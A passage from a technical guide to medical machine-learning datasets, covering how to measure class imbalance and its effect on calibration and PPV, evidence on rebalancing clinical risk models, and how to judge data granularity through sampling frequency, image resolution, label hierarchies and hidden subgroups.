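The LRID is 0 for equal classes, 713 for 500/490/10 and 945 for 500/10/10. Because it is a test statistic, it grows with the number of records, and doubling every count doubles it. *An Experimental Study of Class Imbalance in Federated Learning* (2021) removes this effect by dividing the LRID by its largest possible value, which gives a result from 0 to 1. For *n* records and *C* classes, that maximum is 2*n* ln *C*, reached when all the records are in one class.

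| Class counts | Imbalance ratio | ID (total variation) | LRID | LRID divided by its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340 / 330 / 330 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.2 | 0.00 |
| 500 / 490 / 10 | 50 | 0.97 | 713 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 / 980 / 20 | 50 | 0.97 | 1,426 | 0.32 |
| 500 / 10 / 10 | 50 | 1.94 | 945 | 0.83 |

The table shows a flaw in each of the first three measures. The ratio is the same for the last three datasets. The ID is higher for the almost perfectly even dataset in the first row than for the one with 1% hypertrophy, because two classes in the first row each have just under a third of the records and the formula adds a whole point for the second of them. The raw LRID makes 1,000/980/20 look more uneven than 500/10/10 only because the first dataset has more records. The last column has none of these problems. The Hill number of order 1 ranks the datasets in the same order as the last column,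 with 2.10 effective classes for 500/490/10 and 1.21 for 500/10/10. Becker and colleagues also warn against using the ID or the LRID to compare datasets with different numbers of classes.

### PTB-XL and records with several labels

Becker and colleagues report an imbalance ratio of 3.59 for PTB-XL, rising to 8.77 in a subset with 250 normal recordings and 4,750 others. The ratio doesn't show which class is scarce. Normal recordings are the largest class in the full dataset but probably the smallest in this subset, in which case its largest class has about 2,190 recordings. The ratio also changed in subsets that weren't designed to alter the class balance, to 3.24 in one with mostly men and 4.41 in one from a single device.

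All three measures assume that each record belongs to exactly one class, but many PTB-XL recordings belong to several. Wagner and colleagues' counts for the five broad classes range from 2,655 for hypertrophy to 9,528 for normal, which gives the reported ratio of 3.59. The five counts add up to 27,826, although the dataset has only 21,837 recordings. The class shares therefore sum to 127%, so neither the ID nor the LRID has a clear meaning.

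A simple solution is to treat each label as a separate yes-or-no question. Hypertrophy is present in 12% of recordings, so recordings without it outnumber those with it by 7.2 to 1. For the normal class, the ratio is 1.3 to 1. These ratios also match the task of a multi-label model, which predicts each label separately. Rebalancing is harder when recordings have several labels. If many recordings with hypertrophy also show an ST/T change, copying them makes ST/T changes more common too.

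Even correct counts can mislead, because they treat every record as equally informative. Fifty infarction recordings from five patients count the same as fifty from fifty patients. *Intrinsic Dimensionality as a Model-Free Measure of Class Imbalance* (Eser and Akbaş, 2025) instead estimates how many independent directions the records of each class vary in, and gives more weight to classes with more of them. On five datasets this worked better than weighting or resampling by class size, and combining it with those methods improved results further. The idea is similar to Couch and colleagues' measure of variety within classes.

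### Equal classes and real prevalence

A developer can compare a dataset's class shares with equal shares or with the prevalence at the clinic. Comparing with equal shares, as the METRIC framework does, shows whether the model will have enough examples of each class to learn it. Comparing with the clinic's prevalence shows whether the model's alarms will be correct as often, and its predicted risks as accurate, in the clinic as in testing.

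The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. It depends on the sensitivity, the specificity and the prevalence, π:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and clinicians use it on 10,000 patients.

| Prevalence | Patients with the condition | Correct alarms | False alarms | PPV |
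|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 2% | 200 | 180 | 980 | 16% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 45 | 995 | 4% |

The model is the same in every row. A company that tested it on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients could truthfully report that nine in ten alarms were correct, but a clinic where 2% of patients are sick would get more than five false alarms for each correct one.

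Sensitivity, specificity and AUC do not depend on the class shares in the test data, because each is calculated within one class or by comparing one class with the other. Accuracy, PPV and the area under the precision-recall curve do. That area summarises PPV across all levels of sensitivity, and for a model that guesses at random it equals the prevalence. One sepsis model discussed below has an area of 0.97, but the outcome it predicts is survival, and 92.6% of patients survived, so guessing would score about 0.93. Its AUC is only 0.70.

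A test set with extra cases of a rare disease is therefore fine for estimating sensitivity, as long as those cases come from the same kind of patients the clinic sees. If they come from a specialist ward, where the disease is more advanced, the estimated sensitivity will be too high. The developer also has to calculate the PPV for the clinic's prevalence, as in the table.

### Ways to rebalance the training data

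Suppose a training set has 2,000 patients, of whom 100 have the outcome. Developers commonly use one of these methods:

- Random undersampling keeps the 100 patients with the outcome and a random 100 of the others. It throws away 1,800 records.
- Random oversampling draws from the 100 patients repeatedly until there are 1,900 records with the outcome. Each patient appears 19 times on average.
- SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, invents new patients with the outcome. It takes a real one, finds the five most similar patients with the same outcome, picks one of them, and places the new patient at a random point on the line between the two.
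- Class weights leave the records alone and multiply the error on each patient with the outcome, here by 19.

If SMOTE combines a 60-year-old with a systolic blood pressure of 100 and an 80-year-old with a pressure of 140, a new patient a quarter of the way from the first to the second is 65 with a pressure of 110, which is plausible. But a patient can't be a quarter of the way between "pregnant" and "not pregnant", so software has to round such values or use a variant of SMOTE designed for categories.

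A class weight of 19 has the same effect on the average error as 19 copies of each example, so weighting is no gentler than oversampling. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a hospital alarm system whose developers rejected oversampling because it would distort the base rate of 4.4%, but then gave each event a weight of about 22. That weight inflates the predicted odds by the same factor as oversampling to equal classes would, and their later calibration step has to undo it.

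The developer must set the test records aside before any rebalancing. If oversampling comes first, copies of one patient's record can end up in both the training and the test data. SMOTE can leak in the same way, because a synthetic training record may be nearly identical to a real test record. *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (2020) shows this on artificial data and warns that the resulting scores mostly reflect how well the model memorised its examples.

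### Correcting the risks afterwards

A model trained on rebalanced data learns risks for a population that doesn't exist. Bayes' rule shows by how much they are wrong. For a patient with characteristics *x*,

$$\frac{P(\text{disease}\mid x)}{P(\text{no disease}\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid\text{disease})}{P(x\mid\text{no disease})}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The left side is the patient's odds of disease. The first factor on the right describes how typical the patient is of each class, and the second is the odds of disease in the population. Random over- or undersampling leaves the first factor unchanged, because it picks patients within each class at random. Only the second factor changes, from the odds at the true prevalence to the odds at the training prevalence, π_s. We can therefore swap it back:

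$$\text{true odds} = \text{predicted odds}\times\frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_s/(1-\pi_s)}$$

Suppose the true prevalence is 2% but half the training cases have the disease. A predicted risk of 0.8 means odds of 4. The correction multiplies them by 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204, which gives odds of 0.082, a risk of about 0.08. A predicted risk of 0.5 becomes 0.02, and only patients with a prediction above 0.98 have a better than even chance of having the disease.

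The correction multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking of patients or the AUC. It also explains a result that recurs in the studies below. Training on equal classes and flagging everyone above 0.5 amounts to training on the original data and flagging everyone above the prevalence. At a prevalence of 2%, a threshold of 2% means accepting up to 49 false alarms for each correct one. That may be acceptable for a cheap blood test but not for an operation, and a developer who rebalances by habit and keeps the 0.5 threshold accepts it without noticing.

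Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, tested a correction of this type in simulations and on data from the International Stroke Trial. Models trained on balanced data had very poor calibration, which the correction generally improved without changing the AUC. The formula assumes that the model learned the rebalanced data accurately. SMOTE breaks the assumption about the first factor, because its synthetic patients are not a random draw from the real ones.

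### Evidence from clinical risk models

The modern argument against rebalancing began with logistic regression, a simple and widely used formula for risk. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) used records of 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour in or near an ovary. Of these tumours, 20% were malignant. The researchers predicted malignancy from the woman's age, the tumour's diameter and the number of small growths inside it. They trained models on four-fifths of the women, with and without rebalancing, and tested them on the rest.

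The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without rebalancing, but rebalancing made the predicted risks much too high. The calibration intercept is the amount we would have to add to the logarithm of the predicted odds to make the risks right on average. It was about 0.05 without rebalancing and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it. At −1.5, a woman whose true risk is 10% gets a prediction of about 33%.

At the usual threshold of 0.5, rebalancing raised sensitivity for malignant tumours from about 30% to about 70% and lowered specificity from 96% to about 75%. Lowering the threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, gave similar figures without rebalancing. When van den Goorbergh and colleagues accounted for the harm of false alarms, using the rebalanced models to decide whom to refer at thresholds of 0.3 or higher did more harm than referring nobody. In 24 simulated scenarios,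 with outcomes as rare as 1%, rebalancing never raised the median AUC.

Logistic regression has few adjustable parameters, so more flexible models might have behaved differently. *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) tested six types of model, each without rebalancing and with each of four rebalancing methods, on 2,000 simulated datasets in each of 18 scenarios. The outcome occurred in 50%, 20% or 2% of patients, depending on the scenario. On average, no rebalanced model was better calibrated than the same type of model trained on the original data.

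Results for discrimination depended on the model. When 2% of patients had the outcome, every method improved discrimination for support vector machines, which separate the classes with a boundary, and random forests, which average many decision trees. Every method worsened it for XGBoost, which builds its trees one after another to correct earlier errors. Adjusting the predicted risks afterwards corrected their average level but not their spread. After this adjustment, undersampling still gave support vector machines and random forests a slight advantage in some scenarios.

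They repeated the comparison on 34,098 intensive-care patients in Boston, 17% of whom died within 90 days. All the rebalanced models overestimated the risk of death, including the random forests trained on oversampled data, which had been well calibrated in most simulations. A random forest trained on the original data had the best discrimination.

*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test on real data, covering ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients and outcomes in 1.9% to 34.9% of cases. The researchers invited the developers of several published models to retrain them with equal class shares, using oversampling, undersampling or SMOTE, and to change nothing else. They did not rebalance the test data. The median AUC fell by 0.002 with oversampling, 0.004 with undersampling and 0.01 with SMOTE. The Brier score, the average squared gap between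 the predicted risk and what happened, rose by 0.029 to 0.080, meaning the predictions were less accurate. The researchers report a median fall of 0.1 in the area under the precision-recall curve for over- and undersampling, but the median in their results for individual models is about 0.01.

We can test the odds correction against their results. If rebalancing to equal classes only inflates the odds, the calibration intercept should be close to the log of the true odds, ln(π/(1 − π)).

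| Outcome and model | Share with outcome | Expected intercept | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in Pima women, logistic regression | 34.9% | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.61 | −0.67 |
| Raised ketones, logistic regression | 21.6% | −1.29 | −1.38 | −1.32 | −1.27 |
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Death in intensive care, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |
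| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |

The match is almost exact for logistic regression, so one multiplication can undo most of the damage. The match is also close in every row for undersampling. The boosted models trained on copied or invented patients often shifted much less, probably because a flexible model can learn to recognise the copies and raise the risk only for very similar patients. Applying the formula to the oversampled intensive-care model would push its risks far too low. Such models need recalibration on untouched validation data instead.

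Two of the ten datasets show the extremes. For low blood sugar in intensive care (3.7 million measurements, 1.9% low), undersampling raised a random forest's AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but worsened its Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118. For cardiovascular death in 5,636 people with prediabetes, undersampling cut the AUC from 0.73 to 0.65, and SMOTE cut it to 0.62. Discarding records does less harm when there are millions of them than when there are a few thousand. Andersen and colleagues tested only equal classes. A milder adjustment, such as one case to four others, might do less harm.

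### Studies that find gains

Many developers still rebalance, for an understandable reason. *Addressing Class Imbalance in Fetal Health Classification*, which compares rebalancing methods on recordings of unborn babies' heart rates, states that models trained on uneven data tend to favour the common class and miss the rare cases that matter most. Evidence on when rebalancing helps is still scattered across diseases and types of model, according to *Resampling methods for class imbalance in clinical prediction models*, a review protocol by Abdelhay, Shatnawi and colleagues (2025).

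Welvaars, Oosterhoff and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance problem (IRCIP)*, report some of the largest gains from rebalancing. They predicted which of 7,570 urology patients in Amsterdam would return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days, and 10% did. With ADASYN, a relative of SMOTE, the AUC of a random forest rose from 0.82 to 0.96 and that of a neural network from 0.74 to 0.93. The predicted risks were too high after rebalancing, as in the other studies.

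There are good reasons to doubt the gains in AUC. Welvaars and colleagues resampled only the training data, but they calculated the scores by cross-validation within each resampled dataset, so the records they tested on may have been rebalanced too. Their figures for logistic regression also suggest this. After undersampling, its AUC stayed at 0.77, while its sensitivity rose from 9% to 66% and its PPV from 53% to 70%. If 10% of the tested patients had returned, those figures would require a specificity of 97%, which is hard to reconcile with an AUC of 0.77. If half had returned, they would require only 72%. Undersampling, which creates no copies, raised the random forest's AUC only to 0.83. The big gains came from methods that create synthetic patients, as we would expect if the test data contained synthetic records closely related to the training patients.

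Other gains from balancing are real but depend on the threshold. In *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?* (2022), balancing considerably improved the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV, for every type of model at a fixed threshold of 0.5. When the researchers chose the best threshold for each model, balancing helped only the weak ones, a small neural network and a support vector machine. The strongest models did best with a tuned threshold and no balancing.

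This accounts for much of the disagreement. Researchers who want a yes-or-no answer, leave the threshold at 0.5 and measure sensitivity or F1 will see rebalancing help, while those who want a risk and measure AUC and calibration will see it do nothing or cause harm, even with the same model. Rebalancing can improve ranking when the model is weak or its training fails because one class is very small, as Carriero and colleagues found for support vector machines.

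*Hip fracture risk prediction in older adults* found that the share of fracture patients in the training sample that gave the best ranking differed from the share that gave the most accurate risk estimates. Recalibrating afterwards greatly improved the risk estimates and preserved the ranking. A standard regression model ranked patients as well as the more complex forest model. Both had a concordance (the equivalent of AUC for time-to-event data) of 0.770.

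### Rare diseases in image models

The case for oversampling is strongest for neural networks that read images. These networks learn from small batches, often of 32 images, and update their weights after each one. In PadChest, 0.35% of images show pneumothorax, so 89% of batches that size would contain no case. The network has to learn what a collapsed lung looks like from a few scattered examples, whereas logistic regression only has to weight measurements that people have already chosen.

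Buda and colleagues (2018), the source of Becker and colleagues' formula for the imbalance ratio, tested this on handwritten digits and everyday photographs after making some classes artificially scarce. Oversampling the rare classes until all were equal gave the best ranking in almost every case and did not make the networks overfit. They still advised correcting the output for the true class frequencies. Digits and photographs have cleaner labels than X-rays, so the results are encouraging for medicine but don't prove that oversampling works there.

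With images too, part of the apparent benefit comes from the threshold. Rajaraman, Ganesan and Antani (2022), in *Deep learning model calibration for improving performance in class-imbalanced medical image classification*, trained networks to find tuberculosis on chest X-rays and diabetic eye disease on photographs of the retina, with between 20 and 100 diseased images for every 100 normal ones. Adjusting the networks' probabilities after training improved classification significantly at a threshold of 0.5, but not at a threshold tuned for each network. They did not test oversampling. The link that Couch and colleagues found between class balance and accuracy needs the same caution, since a network that rarely predicts a rare class can still rank the images well.

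Oversampling also repeats any other features the rare images share. In PadChest, most of the 306 training images with pneumothorax came from the Philips scanner, which supplied only about half of the other training images. To equalise the classes, a developer would show the network each of the 306 images about 280 times, which would also repeat the Philips scanner's texture. Importing abnormal images from another hospital is even riskier, as the losses in the mammography study showed. A developer who oversamples a rare finding should therefore correct the probabilities afterwards and test on images in their original proportions, separately for each scanner.

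### When prevalence at the clinic differs

The odds correction also works when the training data weren't rebalanced but the model is used where the disease is rarer. Suppose a model was trained on emergency patients, 10% of whom had an infarction, and family doctors want to use it on patients with chest pain, 2% of whom have one. A predicted risk of 30% means odds of 0.43. Multiplying these by (0.02/0.98)/(0.10/0.90), or 0.18, gives corrected odds of 0.079, a risk of about 7%.

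This correction is right only if patients with an infarction look the same in both places, and patients without one do too. Statisticians call this label shift. Prevalence can also differ because the mix of patients differs, even though similar patients have the same risk in both places. This is called covariate shift, and the correction then makes predictions worse. In the chest-pain clinic from the first section, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of patients in the four age bands have an infarction, or 10.1% overall. Another clinic has the same risk at each age but older patients, with 10%, 20%, 50% and 20% of them in the four bands, so its prevalence is 18.5%. A model that uses age already gives the right risk there, such as 20% for a patient aged 75. The correction would double the odds and raise that risk to 34%.

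The developer can't tell from prevalence alone which of the two shifts has happened, but can find out by running the model on recent patients at the new clinic and comparing the average predicted risk with the share who had the condition. In the second example both are 18.5%, so no correction is needed. If the average prediction is too high or too low, the developer can multiply all the predicted odds by a constant factor until the average matches the share. Often both kinds of shift are present, and family doctors also see milder disease than emergency departments do. A constant factor is then not enough, and the developer has to compare predicted risk with the observed rate separately at low, medium and high predictions.

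The estimate of local prevalence has to be fairly precise. If 8 of 400 patients at the new clinic have the condition, the best estimate is 2%, but the prevalence could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 4%. A predicted risk of 0.8 from a model trained on equal classes then corresponds to a true risk of between 4% and 14%. A year of the clinic's records will usually give a more precise estimate.

Some products display only an alarm and hide the predicted risk. A hospital can't correct the risk in those products, but it can estimate the PPV of their alarms. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90% and the product flags 13.2% of patients, the prevalence is about (0.132 − 0.10)/0.80 = 4%, because a tenth of healthy patients would trigger an alarm. The PPV is then 27%. If the hospital finds that too low, it has to ask the manufacturer for a higher threshold.

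When the output is a well-calibrated risk, the threshold can stay where it is. A hospital that refers patients whose risk is above 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary referrals for each necessary one. That judgement doesn't depend on how common the disease is, although the number of referrals does.

All these corrections require knowing each class's share of the original training data. A developer who enriches a dataset with rare cases should document the number of records in each class before and after, and how the extra records were chosen. A model trained on PTB-XL can rank patients, but its predicted risks need recalibration at every hospital that uses them, because the dataset's class frequencies are not real prevalences.

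## Judging whether the data are detailed enough

A dataset can contain the right patients in the right proportions and still be useless because its records leave out details the decision depends on. For example, a label may read "kidney disease" when the doctor needs to know the stage. Schwabe and colleagues define this property, granularity, as how appropriate the level of detail is. The four granularity measures that Becker and colleagues collected are simpler than this definition because they only involve counting.

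| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of columns | variables recorded for each patient | whether staff filled them in, and whether they matter |
| Sampling frequency | measurements per second, or per millimetre | whether the original recording was that detailed |
| Image resolution | pixels in each direction | how much of the body one pixel covers |
| Label granularity | the most specific categories in the label scheme | whether the labellers used them, and used them alike |

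PTB-XL has 26 columns of patient and recording details and a sampling frequency of 500 Hz, or 500 measurements per second. The three altered subsets have the same values, because neither figure depends on which recordings remain. The signals in the single-device subset were more irregular, with an average entropy of 0.13 compared with 0.10 in the full dataset. This may mean that noise hides some of their detail, even though their sampling frequency is the same.

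The column count is the weakest of the four measures. Only 37% of the entries in PTB-XL's 26 columns contain a value, so the average recording has about ten. Becker and colleagues warn that empty or redundant columns raise the count. Replacing one diagnosis column with five yes-or-no columns raises it by four without adding information. It is more useful to list the variables a clinician would want for the decision and count how many the dataset has. Suppose a stroke model needs ten such variables. A table with 200 columns may contain seven, but if two of those are empty for most patients, it effectively supplies five. Using extra columns as inputs also means the model needs more patients.

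### How often to sample a heartbeat

The sampling frequency is *f* = 1/*T*, where *T* is the time between two measurements. To find the lowest adequate frequency, we replace *T* with the duration of the shortest feature that matters, *T*_min, and require two measurements within it:

$$f_{min} = \frac{2}{T_{min}}$$

Recording a 10 ms notch in the heartbeat's curve requires a sampling rate of at least 2/0.010 = 200 Hz. A 500 Hz recording meets this requirement, but a 100 Hz copy of it does not, because it keeps only swings that last 20 ms or longer. Downsampling software normally filters out the faster swings first. If it doesn't, they appear in the copy as slower swings that were not in the original, an effect called aliasing. For example, 60 Hz mains interference looks like a 40 Hz wave in a 100 Hz copy.

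The rule gives only a minimum. Suppose a triangular spike is 10 ms wide at its base and we take its tallest unfiltered measurement as its height.

| Sampling frequency | Time between measurements | Lowest reading, as a share of the true height |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Hz | 1 ms | 90% |
| 500 Hz | 2 ms | 80% |
| 200 Hz | 5 ms | 50% |
| 100 Hz | 10 ms | 0% |

At 200 Hz the spike is always visible but may appear at half its true height. At 100 Hz it can fall between two measurements and be missed. Even 500 Hz is too slow for some purposes. A pacemaker's pulse, for example, lasts about half a millisecond, so the rule calls for 4,000 Hz.

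Experiments with neural networks often favour much lower sampling frequencies. Singstad and Muten (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Downsampled ECGs and Alternative Loss Functions*, trained the same type of network to recognise 30 heart conditions from 81,327 ten-second recordings converted to eight sampling frequencies from 25 to 500 Hz. Accuracy and the F1 score were highest at about 75 Hz. At that frequency, a recording keeps only oscillations with a period of 27 ms or longer.

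The network's design may be one reason. Its first layer processes seven measurements at a time, which cover 14 ms at 500 Hz and 93 ms at 75 Hz, the latter being about the length of a heartbeat's main spike. But widening this window at higher frequencies did not bring the same improvement, so Singstad and Muten leave the explanation open. The choice of conditions probably matters too, because many of the most common labels concern rhythm, such as the 19,303 recordings of a slow but regular heartbeat, and rhythm shows in the spacing of beats more than in their fine shape. Singstad and Muten also had no separate test set, so the best frequency could differ on new recordings.

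They contrast their result with an earlier study of networks that locate the main spike, in which accuracy fell steeply below 250 Hz and hardly improved between 250 and 2,000 Hz. The best frequency also differs between other tasks. *Electrocardiogram sampling frequency for the optimal performance of complexity analysis* reports 125 Hz as the best frequency for identifying people with intermittent atrial fibrillation from an ECG taken while their rhythm was normal. In *Atrial fibrillation classification based on the 2D representation of minimal subset ECG*, 300 Hz gave a better F1 score than 200 or 500 Hz. *A novel approach to classification of ECG arrhythmia types with latent ODEs* (2025) reports that accuracy for normal beats was 98.0% at 360 Hz and 97.7% at both 90 and 45 Hz. This doesn't show that low frequencies are adequate for other beats, because normal beats are usually the easiest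 to recognise.

On this evidence, the useful sampling rate ranges from about 75 Hz for a mixed list of conditions to about 250 or 300 Hz for locating spikes or classifying atrial fibrillation. Developers should still keep the original recordings, because software can make a 100 Hz copy at any time but can't restore the lost detail. The time saved by using a lower rate is also modest. In *ECGXtract* (2025), training the network took 17 minutes at 500 Hz and 9 minutes at 100 Hz. Software can convert a 100 Hz recording to 500 Hz only by drawing a smooth curve through the measurements. A dataset of such recordings would still count as 500 Hz, so a reviewer should check the frequency content of a few. If they contain nothing above 50 Hz, they were probably once 100 Hz recordings.

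### Pixels and millimetres

Image resolution, the number of pixels in each direction, can mislead because it doesn't include the physical size of each pixel. If a mammogram covers an area 240 mm high, the pixels are 0.47 mm high in an image of 512 pixels from top to bottom and 0.15 mm high in one of 1,600. By the same two-measurement rule, a speck of calcium 0.5 mm across needs pixels of 0.25 mm or less, so the image has to be at least 960 pixels high. A close-up of an area 60 mm high would need only 240 pixels.

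The detail in a CT scan depends on slice thickness as well as pixel size. Two scans of a 300 mm chest can both have 512 × 512 pixels per slice, while one has 60 slices of 5 mm and the other has 300 slices of 1 mm. A nodule 2.5 mm across fills at most half the thickness of a 5 mm slice, so its brightness blends with that of the surrounding lung and it may not be visible.

Buyukdemirci and Saritas (2026), in *Impact of Input Resolution on Mammographic Mass Detection*, trained 18 detection networks at six image sizes, from 512 × 416 to 1,600 × 1,280 pixels, and scored each by its average precision. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a network finds more masses with fewer false alarms. A mass counts as found if the predicted and true boxes overlap by at least half.

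| Masses | Median gain in average precision, from lowest to highest resolution |
|---|---|
| All | 0.034 (0.626 to 0.660) |
| Smallest third | 0.074 (0.367 to 0.441) |
| Medium third | 0.007 |
| Largest third | 0.032 |

For medium masses, performance had almost levelled off at the lowest resolution. Small masses, which are the hardest to find and often the most important to find early, gained ten times as much from higher resolution. The overall figure of 0.034 does not show this difference. The two-pixel rule would not have predicted the gain, because even a 5 mm mass covers about 11 pixels at the lowest resolution in our example, and while two pixels may be enough to detect an object, recognising it takes more.

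Results for chest X-rays are similar. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) compares images of 224 × 224 and 512 × 512 pixels and reports that higher resolution helped most with small spots and findings that depend on a sharp boundary. *Chest X-ray Foundation Model with Global and Local Representations Integration* (2025) reports better results as the images grew from 224 to 512 pixels on each side, but the researchers had to train the network at 224 pixels first, because one that started at high resolution learned nothing useful. If a developer tries high resolution once and sees no gain, the cause may therefore be failed training rather than a lack of useful detail in the larger images.

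On microscope slides, finer resolution means that an image tile with a fixed number of pixels covers less tissue. At 0.25 micrometres per pixel, a cell nucleus 8 micrometres wide spans 32 pixels, but a network's 224-pixel tile covers a strip of tissue only 56 micrometres wide, a handful of cells. At 2 micrometres per pixel, the same tile covers 448 micrometres, enough to judge how the cells are arranged, but each nucleus spans only four pixels. Some cancers need both views, so a single resolution figure isn't enough to judge whether a slide collection has the necessary detail.

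### How specific the labels and codes are

Label schemes often form a tree. A chest X-ray may be labelled "abnormal", more specifically "pneumonia", and more specifically still "COVID-19 pneumonia". Label granularity is the number of leaves, the categories with nothing below them. This number depends on how far down the tree the developer goes. PTB-XL has five classes if we use the broad diagnoses and up to 71 if we use every standard statement.

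Diagnosis codes in hospital records have much larger trees. SNOMED CT is a clinical vocabulary that links concepts by "is a" relations. For example, stage 5 chronic kidney disease is a chronic kidney disease, which is a renal impairment. Hospitals that use the International Classification of Diseases can translate their codes into SNOMED CT. OHDSI, a large international network of health databases, uses SNOMED CT as its standard for diagnoses, according to *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*.

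This common tree lets us compare how specific different hospitals' records are. *Concept Prevalence* (Ostropolets, 2020) does this for kidney disease in six databases. The table shows the share of records at two neighbouring levels of the tree.

| Database | "Chronic kidney disease" | "Chronic kidney disease stage 5" |
|---|---|---|
| DA (France) | 94% | 5% |
| JMDC (Japan) | 90% | 9% |
| LPD (Australia) | 32% | 45% |
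| CUMC (US hospital) | 25% | 64% |
| AmbEMR (US outpatient records) | 17% | 69% |
| MDCD (US insurance claims) | 13% | 68% |

The French records rarely give the stage of kidney disease, while most of the American ones do. Part of this difference may come from which patients the databases cover. People with stage 5 disease often need dialysis several times a week, and each visit can create a record, so a database that covers dialysis will look more specific than one that doesn't. Counting each patient once would reduce this effect.

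Ostropolets, Reich and colleagues, in *Characterizing database granularity using SNOMED-CT hierarchy*, turned such comparisons into a score for the whole database. They tested three ways of calculating it on 22 databases. All three consistently sorted the databases into low, moderate and high granularity, and the groups matched the type of source and the country. But the scores ranked databases poorly within each group and were inconsistent for small databases. A developer can therefore use the score to notice that two hospitals code at very different levels of detail, but a small difference between scores means little.

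The tree is also uneven. *Logical definition-based identification of potential missing concepts in SNOMED CT* counted 361,461 concepts, 47% of them at level 10 or deeper, and identified another 23,031 that may be missing. If an intermediate concept is missing, everything below it sits one level too high, so a code at level 8 in one branch may be as specific as a code at level 10 in another.

Becker and colleagues warn that more specific labels bring more label noise and more rare classes. If a cardiologist is right 95% of the time at each of four levels of detail, the most specific label is right only 81% of the time (0.95⁴). If a developer splits a dataset's 600 infarctions by location into groups of 300, 150, 80, 40, 20 and 10, class balance gets worse, and a test set with a tenth of the records will contain about one example of the rarest location.

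It is still wise to store the most specific label that experts can give reliably, because a developer can merge specific labels into broad ones in seconds, but splitting a broad label requires experts to reread every record.

### Hidden subclasses

When a label is too broad, a model may learn to recognise only some of the cases it covers. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues drew attention to this in 2020, in *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging*. In a well-known example, many patients whose X-rays show a collapsed lung already have a chest drain, which is easy to see, and a model may learn to look for the drain.

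In a hypothetical test set, 80 of 100 images of a collapsed lung show a drain, and the model detects 90% of these but only 40% of the others. Its overall sensitivity is 80%. In an emergency department, where perhaps one in ten patients with a collapsed lung already has a drain, its sensitivity would be 45%, and nearly all the people it missed would be untreated patients who need the alarm.

A simple comparison would reveal the problem if staff had recorded the drain, but they usually haven't. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically relevant failures don't always match the traits in developers' records, and that many methods for training fairer models assume someone already knows the groups.

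Newer methods therefore search for the groups automatically. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) trained a classifier, then used DOMINO, a program that finds groups of records on which a classifier may fail. It compared these groups with the usual ones based on age, sex and other recorded traits. DOMINO's groups change with its random starting point, so the paper averaged each record's results over several runs. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* presents an algorithm that also describes each group it finds in terms clinicians can understand. The algorithm found groups on which a model that predicts when patients will deteriorate performed significantly worse.

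A search like this can find groups in which the model performs poorly just by chance. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80%, and we randomly divide 1,000 patients with the disease into 50 groups of 20. There is about an 80% chance that in at least one group the model detects the disease in 12 or fewer patients, a sensitivity of 60% or less. Developers should therefore treat the groups a search finds as possible weaknesses, ask a clinician what the patients have in common, and test the model on new patients of the same kind.

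### How hard the classes are to tell apart

Counting labels also ignores how similar the classes are. A scheme with two classes can require more detail than one with ten if the two are adjacent early stages of the same tumour. *Measuring Dataset Granularity* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2019) proposes a measure that accounts for this similarity. It uses the distances between records, calculated from the features of a trained network. A dataset is fine-grained by this measure if records in the same class are far apart compared with records in different classes.

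They set three conditions, or axioms, for any such measure. Moving records of the same class closer together and records of different classes further apart must never make the dataset look finer. Renaming the classes must not change the result. Multiplying all distances by the same number, as when switching from centimetres to inches, must not change it either.

Cui and colleagues found five measures that satisfy all three. They tested them on CIFAR-100, a set of small everyday pictures with 20 broad classes of five specific classes each, by replacing broad labels with specific ones step by step. Four of the five moved steadily towards "finer", as they should. The one they preferred, RankM, represents each class by its medoid, the most central record in the class. For each record *i*, we rank the medoids of all *k* classes by their distance from it and note the rank *R_i* of its own class.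 If *M* is the average of 1/*R_i* over all records, then

$$\text{RankM} = \frac{kM-1}{k-1}$$

RankM is 1 if every record is closest to its own class's medoid, and 0 if its own medoid is always the furthest away. A *low* value therefore means a fine-grained dataset, whereas for the four counts a high value does. Suppose 100 ECGs fall into five classes, and their own class's medoid is the nearest for 70 of them, the second nearest for 20 and the third nearest for 10. *M* is (70 + 20/2 + 10/3)/100 = 0.833, and RankM is (5 × 0.833 − 1)/4 = 0.79. With only two classes, RankM is the share of records that lie closer to their own class's medoid than to the other.

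The measure predicted difficulty well. Its correlation with classification accuracy was 0.998 on versions of the CIFAR pictures. By this measure, datasets known for fine distinctions also contain many easy ones. In a collection of 200 bird species, a subset of 46 was no more fine-grained than a set of ten everyday classes such as cats and ships.

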